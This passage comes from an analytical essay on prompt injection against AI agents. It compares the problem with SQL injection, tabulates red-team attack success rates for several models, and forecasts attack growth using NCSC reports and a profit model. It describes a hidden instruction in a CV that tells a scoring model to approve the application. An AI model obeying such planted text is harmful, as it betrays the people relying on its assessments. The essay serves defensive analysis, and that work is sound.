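Programs use the language SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a field on a web page, such as a search box, and the website passes it to the database, which runs it. Websites can prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

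That cure relies on the database handling commands and data differently. A language model receives one stream of tokens, or short pieces of text, and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions and a stranger's email are both part of that stream. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling the model that scores it to approve the application. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to give such text less weight, but this only makes the model less likely to obey the hidden sentence. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

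He prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises limiting what a deceived model can do. A model reading email from strangers should have no more power than those strangers, and ordinary code should enforce the limit because attackers can't persuade it to make exceptions. He also recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, because attackers will probably need several tries to perfect an attack.

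This advice removes much of the reason to have a consumer agent. People want an agent that reads the airline's email and then rebooks the flight. Companies can compromise by asking the user to confirm each payment, but users who see many requests may start approving them without reading them.

The history of SQL injection also shows that attacks on a known flaw can take years to peak. Researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, and according to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had begun using databases. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He warns that a similar wave may follow if developers build AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection. If prompt injection follows that pattern, the small number of known victims so far is weak evidence that attacks using planted instructions will stay rare.

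The argument shows that no filter will be perfect, but it doesn't establish how much crime will get through. Nobody has eliminated phishing, yet most people with an email account lose nothing to it in a given year.

### What the AI companies reply

The large providers accept that prompt injection will persist. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gavish writes that it isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. The providers say they can make successful attacks rare, and they publish figures for some products.

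The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that model's results from the security testing company Gray Swan, and Anthropic published its browser figure. VentureBeat reported the results for Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, the coding results for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's article on Opus 5 gave the Gray Swan results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, as well as Opus 5's browser result. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's figure from October.

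| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, repeated attempts, improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen, 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Writing code, 1 attempt | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
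| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% |

The rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment, but more than one attempt in six succeeded when it was operating a screen. The Gray Swan test that Opus 4.5 took appears to differ from the later one, so 33.6% and 5.5% don't form a trend. The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same 15-attempt test, where the attack success rate fell by almost two-thirds.

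Opus 5's browser result, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, is the best on the list, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true rate of about 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. Real attackers also invent attacks that the testers didn't think of.

Indirect injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, remains harder to defend against than direct injection, where the attacker types to the model. GPT-6 Sol failed on 0.01% of direct attempts and about 2.9% of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported the same pattern for an earlier OpenAI model. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on the leading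 models of every provider. PromptArmor sells AI risk management services, so it benefits from showing that models fail, while the providers benefit from showing that their models resist attacks.

Repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if each attempt were independent. At 4.7% per attempt, independent attempts would give a 38% chance of at least one success in ten and 99% in 100. Opus 4.5's actual rates were 33.6% and 63%, evidently because some scenarios resisted almost every attempt. A criminal on the open web also has a harder job than a tester, because the criminal gets no report when a planted instruction fails, and a burst of failures may alert the provider.

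### Do cheaper attacks make old base rates useless?

The earlier platforms grew when people did most of the work of an attack. AI can now do much of that work, so the pattern of attacks on those platforms could be a poor guide to attacks on agents.

The best evidence comes from Britain. Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026), in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post on the NCSC's website, announced on 24 November that attacks using AI agents had risen since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally built for testing an organisation's own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. These programs work quickly, search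 exhaustively and cost little to run, but they are noisy, so defenders can spot them easily for now.

The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that security companies were tracking the same rise. Kobie (2026) describes some firms as overwhelmed in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, though others disagreed.

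The rise is recent. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing record numbers of patches but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) still reported no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC announced its "marked rise", without giving a number. The statements may describe different things, since AI-assisted attacks can increase while total attacks hold steady if criminals change tools.

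The profit formula helps to show what cheaper attacks would change. Take the earlier example, in which an attack costs $20,000 to prepare and one cent per attempt. If attackers keep joining until nobody makes a profit, a platform supports the following number of them:

| Users | At present costs | If preparation costs a tenth as much | If both costs fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1 | 3.6 | 10 |
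| 2 million | 2.5 | 4.5 | 25 |
| 200 million | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50 |

When both costs fall to a tenth, attacks rise tenfold at every size, so b stays the same and k rises tenfold. When only preparation gets cheaper, attacks rise most on small platforms and hardly at all on the largest, where attackers had already spread that cost over many users. This would lower b. In both cases the record of earlier platforms still has some value, but with cheap AI, small size no longer protects a platform as it protected the Mac for years. New agents with few users will probably have less of a quiet period than platforms of their size once had.

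AI also makes every other target easier to attack. If badly maintained company systems become easier to break into, criminals who do well there have less reason to learn how to hijack shopping agents. Proofpoint similarly says prompt injection has been slow to catch on because deceiving people still works. And AI does little to relieve other shortages that limit criminals, such as a lack of people willing to move stolen money.

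AI may do more than cut attackers' costs, and this is the strongest reason to doubt that agents will follow the record of older platforms. On 1 December the NCSC responded to a test in which two AI models had broken into the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability", and notes that the network had no deliberately planted flaw. The agency's own post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), says that the progress of such models changes the risk for all organisations. If attackers can cheaply find new flaws in agent software, k could jump as it never did on the older platforms. But the real attacks that the NCSC reported in November still used familiar weaknesses.

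### A forecast for the next 12 months

If the number of people who let an agent act for them triples by December 2027, which is plausible for a group that is still small, attempts grow by a factor of 3^b. That factor is 1.7 at b = 0.5, 3 at b = 1 and 5.2 at b = 1.5.

Google's search for planted instructions found a 32% rise over three months, which compounds to about 3.0 times in a year (1.32⁴). That equals the forecast for b = 1, but the match is partly luck, because OpenClaw and other agents were gaining users quickly during those months. If the number of agent users doubled in that time, b was only 0.4 (ln 1.32 / ln 2).

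The 32% is also imprecise, because Google published no counts. If the number of instructions rose from 25 to 33, the true yearly change could, by chance, be anything from a fall of about 60% to a 24-fold rise. If it rose from 250 to 330, the range would be a 1.6-fold to 5.9-fold rise, which still covers nearly everything from b = 0.5 to b = 1.5.

An attempted attack causes harm only if it succeeds, and the loss then depends on what the agent can access. The next table therefore lists attempts, successes and losses separately. Every figure is a multiple of the level in the past 12 months.

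| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Attempts | 1.7 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Change in success rate | × 0.36 | × 0.6 | × 1 |
| Successes | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Successes per user | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Change in loss per success | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| Total losses | 0.6 | 2.7 | 10.4 |

The low case takes the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, from 5.5% to 2.0%, and applies it to all attacks. That is generous to the defenders, because many people will use older or weaker models, and because better models do nothing for a person who installs a fake helper program by hand. In the high case, attackers adapt as fast as defences improve. The changes in loss per success are guesses about how many users will connect their agents to payment services, and nobody has published the data to replace them. (IBM's average of $5.89 million for a breach caused by prompt injection, which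 Cross cites, describes organisations and is no help with households.)

In the middle case, there are more victims in total, but the average user is safer than before. If AI halved all of the attackers' costs and they responded as the profit formula predicts, attempts would double again and successes per user would rise from 0.6 to 1.2 times the present level, leaving the average user less safe than now. Whether agents become riskier for the average user therefore depends more on attackers' costs and on defences than on how many people start using them.

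The middle case is the best single guess, but the direction of attempts is much more certain than the size of losses, because one campaign can cause most of a year's harm. If Tencent's $2.3 million figure is right, one repeat of ClawHavoc would add as much as all the growth forecast for a mild year.

For that reason it helps to forecast large campaigns separately. In 2026, malicious agent add-ons reached more than 200,000 installations in each of two campaigns, ClawHavoc (by Tencent's count) and the July campaign, which reached 1.7 million. If such campaigns arrive at random at a rate of two a year, the chance of at least one in the next 12 months is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two cases, Tencent gave no source for its count, and most of the July victims were probably professionals. The chance would be lower for a campaign that relied on planted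 instructions alone, because none has yet reached consumers on a large scale.

### Published forecasts and how they have fared

Few published forecasts of agent abuse give a number and a date. In 2026, Google expected attempts at indirect prompt injection to grow soon in scale and sophistication, because agents were becoming more valuable targets and attackers were automating their work. Criminals were selling tools for these attacks by July, which supports the prediction about sophistication. The prediction about scale remains untested until somebody repeats the web search. David C predicted a wave of breaches but gave no date, so no outcome could prove him wrong.

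The NCSC's formal assessments are easier to check because they use a fixed scale of likelihood and name a period. In January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. The agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks only from September 2026, eight months after that period ended. AI may well have added to attacks earlier, but attack counts don't separate its contribution from other causes. The forecast was probably right about the direction, but its timing is unproven.

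NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, made several judgements that the record can now test:

- **AI would increase attacks mainly by improving existing methods.** The agency thought new kinds of attack much less likely to account for the growth. This has held so far, since the attacks it reported in November used known weaknesses.
- **Attackers would almost certainly exploit AI systems connected to other systems.** They have done so, mostly by putting malware in add-ons. The assessment also named indirect prompt injection as a method, and confirmed cases of that are still few.
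- **Criminals would get AI tools as a service, and novices would benefit.** Proofpoint's subscriptions from $150 a month and the spread of attack frameworks fit this well.
- **Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely to 2027.** The December test makes this look too cautious. The models attacked a simulated network, so the forecast has not strictly failed, but skilled people seem to be less necessary than the agency expected.

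The forecasts that scored well mostly extended what criminals were already doing, and the doubtful one concerned how fast AI would improve. That is a reason to trust the old record more on methods than on costs. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but leave the attackers' goals much as they are. It is too early to judge its warning in November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, or NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028.

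### Three questions that could settle the dispute

The numbers view and the profit view make different predictions about agents, and public data could test them within about a year.

1. **Will planted instructions grow faster than agent use?** Take Common Crawl's archives for November 2026 and November 2027, run the same search on both, and compare the number of malicious instructions per billion pages. Agent users would come from the companies' published figures. Answer by 31 January 2028.
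2. **Do strict catalogues contain less malware than open ones of the same size?** On 1 June 2027, draw 2,000 skills at random from ClawHub and 2,000 from a catalogue that reviews skills before publishing them and has between half and twice as many installs. Check both samples with VirusTotal and by hand.
3. **Do the biggest campaigns hit the most popular agent?** List the five campaigns that compromise the most consumer agents between 1 January and 31 December 2027, counting only those that two unrelated security companies confirm. Compare the targets with the companies' user figures.

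For the first question, if planted instructions grew faster than agent use, b would be above 1, which would support the numbers view. If use tripled while instructions grew less than 1.7-fold, b would be below 0.5. Cheaper attacks could also raise the count, so the same researchers should measure how much phishing grew over the year, for example using PhishTank, a public list of phishing pages. If planted instructions and phishing grew at the same rate, cheap tools would be a more likely cause than the popularity of agents.

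The second question holds size roughly constant, so the numbers view predicts similar shares of malware. The profit view predicts a large gap, such as the 13-fold difference between the phone stores of Vivo and Huawei. Samples of 2,000 skills from each catalogue are big enough to detect a much smaller gap. If 1% of one catalogue and 3% of the other were malicious, the samples would contain about 20 and 60 malicious skills, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The two catalogues may attract different users, so comparing a second pair would make the answer more reliable.

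OpenClaw drew the first mass attack although it had a tiny fraction of the large chatbots' users. This is evidence against the view that attacks follow user numbers, but one case could be a fluke. If the most popular agent has 60% of all agent users in 2027 and campaigns target agents in proportion to their users, the chance that five campaigns all miss it is 0.4⁵, or 1%. Five misses would therefore be hard to explain if attacks follow user numbers. Five hits would be weaker evidence in favour of that view, because they would happen 8% of the time by proportion alone and could also mean that the most popular agent had the weakest defences.
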